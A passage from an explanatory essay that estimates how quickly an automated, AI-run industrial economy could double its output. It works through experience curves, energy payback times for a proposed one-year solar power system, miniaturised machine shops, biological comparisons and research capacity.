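3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 6 years

Taken literally, this would mean infinite output after six years. Physical limits would stop it before then. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, covering all the world's land with solar panels would supply about 330 times as much power as the world uses now. If industry started at today's size and its energy use grew in line with output, it would run out of land after 8.4 doublings, or just over five years, when it would be doubling every three months. Making materials also takes a minimum amount of energy, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice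 that minimum, so the energy they use per tonne can't keep halving.

The acceleration would probably also start more slowly than this example suggests. Making robots cheaper isn't enough to double the growth rate, because they would be a small part of an automated economy's capital. Steel mills, machine tools and power stations would have to become cheaper too, and those industries already have a lot of experience. Suppose past steel production equals 35 years of output at today's rate. If three doublings of cumulative production halve the cost, steelmakers have to raise the cumulative total eightfold, which means producing another 245 years' worth at today's rate. If output starts to double every year, this takes t years, where:

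(2^t − 1) ÷ 0.693 = 245

The answer is 7.4 years, compared with three years in the example. By then the industry would be about 170 times its original size and close to the limit set by land available for solar power.

### Does experience do the teaching?

The range of one to five doublings corresponds to an experience curve exponent, b, of 1 to 0.2. According to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019), the economist William Nordhaus thinks realistic values are below 0.5, because estimates that ignore innovation from outside the industry are too high. A limit of 0.5 would rule out the fast end of Davidson and Hadshar's range, but not their figure of about a third for the whole economy.

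Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft costs suggests another reason for caution. Labour costs fell quickly with experience, but raw material costs fell by only about 5 percent each time cumulative production doubled. At that rate, halving them would take almost 14 doublings. In an automated economy, materials and equipment would matter far more than labour. But Wright's 5 percent figure may be unusually low, perhaps because material costs were already near their minimum.

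It is also hard to tell whether production itself causes costs to fall. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested several rules for forecasting costs on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. A rule based on cumulative production gave the best forecasts, but one based only on time did almost as well, because production had usually grown steadily.

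The difference would matter if production suddenly grew much faster. Suppose the cost of a machine has been falling by 7 percent a year while cumulative production has grown by 20 percent a year, both at continuous rates. If experience caused the whole fall, b is 0.07 ÷ 0.20, or 0.35. The next table shows what would happen if cumulative production began to double every year.

| Cause of the past fall in cost | New yearly fall (continuous rate) | Time for cost to halve |
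|---|---|---|
| Experience alone | 24% | 2.9 years |
| Half experience, half time | 16% | 4.4 years |
| Time alone | 7% | 9.9 years |

Lafond and colleagues found that experience and the passage of time contributed roughly equally to falling costs for American military products in the Second World War. If experience accounts for only half of Davidson and Hadshar's assumed learning, the growth rate doubles after every six doublings instead of every three, and the successive doubling times add up to 12 years instead of six. Improvements that come with time would shorten the 12 years slightly.

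Time alone doesn't make anything cheaper, and some of the progress that seems to come with time is the result of research. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) treats research as a separate source of learning that depends on research budgets instead of production. Davidson and Hadshar took their figure of three doublings from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which estimated how much additional research it takes to raise productivity. An economy that built more factories without increasing its research might therefore learn much more slowly than their example implies. An automated economy could avoid this by using some of its new computers for research.

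Rockets show how much new designs contribute to lower costs. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, studied 4,405 launches between 1960 and 2025. The average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell by about 21 percent each time the cumulative payload doubled, almost exactly the rate that Davidson and Hadshar use for the whole economy. But within a family of rockets, after allowing for the year of launch, it fell by only about 6 percent per doubling. At that rate, halving the cost takes 11 doublings. Over the past three decades, customers moving to cheaper rockets reduced costs more than improvements within each family did. Robot makers could similarly learn much faster by continually introducing better models than by just making more of the same one.

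### A power system that lasts a year

New energy technology could remove the main limit on a solar-powered economy. Part 4 of Binder's series describes a solar power system that would need very little material because it would last only one year, compared with 25 for today's panels. A one-year life would be long enough in an economy that doubled every few months, since old panels would soon be a tiny share of the total.

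The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which machines would unroll over the ground and fasten with steel staples. Two layers of perovskite, each half a micrometre thick, absorb the light. Perovskite is a type of crystal that can replace silicon in solar cells. Iron-air batteries store power for the night by turning iron ore into metallic iron, and release it by letting the iron rust again.

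With storage and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, building enough capacity to deliver an average of one watt takes 154,000 joules for the panel, 572,000 for electrical equipment and 174,000 for storage. One watt is one joule per second, so the system would pay back that energy in:

900,000 joules ÷ 1 joule per second = 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days

If factories stood next to the panels, the same system would need less transmission equipment and would take only 4.3 days to generate the energy used to build it. Most of the electrical equipment is metal for cables, converters and towers, which takes a lot of energy to make.

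The factories that make the equipment also take energy to build. As with robots, faster growth means that each panel has to cover a larger share of its factory's cost. For a daily growth rate g, Binder's calculation comes to:

10.4g + 154g² = 1

The first term is the energy used to make the power system, and the second is the energy used to build the factories. The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, which means doubling in 13 days, or 16 after allowing for the time needed to process materials and build the plants. Across four versions of the design, with up to 12 days of delay at each step in the supply chain, the shortest doubling time ranges from about ten days to a month.

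These are limits on how fast the energy supply could grow, not forecasts for the whole economy. If energy were completely free but other industries kept roughly their current methods, Binder's model economy would grow at a rate of about 1.5 a year, doubling every five or six months, before accounting for construction delays. Growth would then be limited by how fast the economy could produce machine tools, steel and other capital goods.

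The design uses known physics but assumes decades of engineering progress. Perovskite cells have reached high efficiency in laboratories, but nobody makes this kind of film at scale. Engineers have tested the proposed battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, but a year of service is 8,760 hours. Claude helped design the system and estimated the factories' size and construction time. As a check, Binder replaced the lightweight factories with the capital that today's industries use, and the doubling time rose to 32 days. The result therefore depends much more on whether the panels and batteries would work than on Claude's factory designs.

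Caesium reserves would also limit the first version of the design. They would run out at around 100 terawatts, between two and three doublings of today's world power use, though Binder thinks engineers could design cells without caesium. The payback time might be several times longer if the parts wore out sooner than planned or needed more material. Even 100 days would be much shorter than the 1.57 years he calculates for today's solar farms.

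### Smaller machines and biology

Making machines smaller might speed up the rest of industry. In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), the engineer Carl Feynman proposes shrinking a machine shop to a fifth of its normal length, width and height. Its weight would fall from 6,250 kilograms to 50. A cutting tool moving at its normal speed would have a fifth as far to go, so the shop could produce its own weight in parts about five times as fast. Feynman estimates a doubling time of about five weeks.

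He recognises that some processes, including ovens and electric motors, don't speed up this way. Smaller machines also need more precise parts, because an error that hardly matters in a large gear can jam a tiny one. People would still want full-sized houses and power stations, though many small machines could eventually build larger ones. Nobody has built such a shop, so the five-week figure is much more speculative than the doubling times from input-output tables.

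Living things reproduce faster still. Davidson and Hadshar note that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They chose animals with brains because a useful machine would have to do more than copy itself. This shows that matter can organise itself this quickly, but flies get their food ready-made, without having to mine ore or smelt metal, and they can't build a turbine. However, evolution didn't select flies for the fastest possible growth, so their doubling time isn't a physical limit for machines.

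Nanotechnology would try to combine the speed of biology with the usefulness of machines. Freitas and Merkle trace one approach to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, who suggested using machines to build smaller machines, which would build still smaller ones. Tiny factories would still need energy. Binder expects their energy supply to take weeks to double, much as in his solar design, if they stored power overnight and sent it across a country. If they used power where they collected it, he can't rule out doubling times of several days, though this doesn't show that anyone could build such factories.

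### What human-level AI could still do

Human-level AI would be enough to use all the existing methods. Competent engineers with enough robots could remove offices, redesign buildings to be cheaper and bring back old production methods. A growth rate of 1.12 is 1.65 times Binder's starting figure of 0.68. The same improvement would shorten the range of doubling times that the data support from one to three years to about seven months to two years. An economy that depended on today's solar farms would be near the slow end.

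New technology might also come quickly, because an automated economy could run many AI researchers. At Carlsmith's central estimate of computing needs, ten million of them would need servers costing about $140 billion, much less than the five largest technology investors spent in 2025. The world now employs roughly ten million human researchers, and the AI researchers could work more than four times as many hours.

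Bloom's figures give a rough idea of what this could achieve. If all past research adds up to 25 years of work at today's pace, doubling productivity would mean raising that total eightfold, which would take another 175 years' worth. A hundred million AI researchers working nonstop would do about 44 years' worth each year, so they could double productivity in about four years. This assumes that they wouldn't get in each other's way, and that laboratories and test equipment would grow as fast as their numbers.

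Those are large assumptions. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Besiroglu and Erdil argued that calling what AI might do an "intelligence explosion" is as misleading as calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Abundant thinking, like abundant power, would be only one of many changes needed. More researchers can test more designs at once, but they can't finish a year-long test in a month. If a solar film needed three successive redesigns, each tested outdoors for a year, the testing would take three years with either a thousand researchers or ten million. Engineers can sometimes use extra heat or light to age materials faster, though they have to check that the results match normal wear.

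More capable AI would help most with work like this. It might need fewer rounds of testing because it could predict which designs would fail, and it might learn more from each batch of robots. If AI never surpassed people, doubling times of weeks would therefore probably arrive later, but industry could still double in a year or less. Nanotechnology is the hardest case to judge, because people have discussed it since 1959 without building a general-purpose nanofactory. Nobody knows whether building one mainly requires more researchers or better ones.
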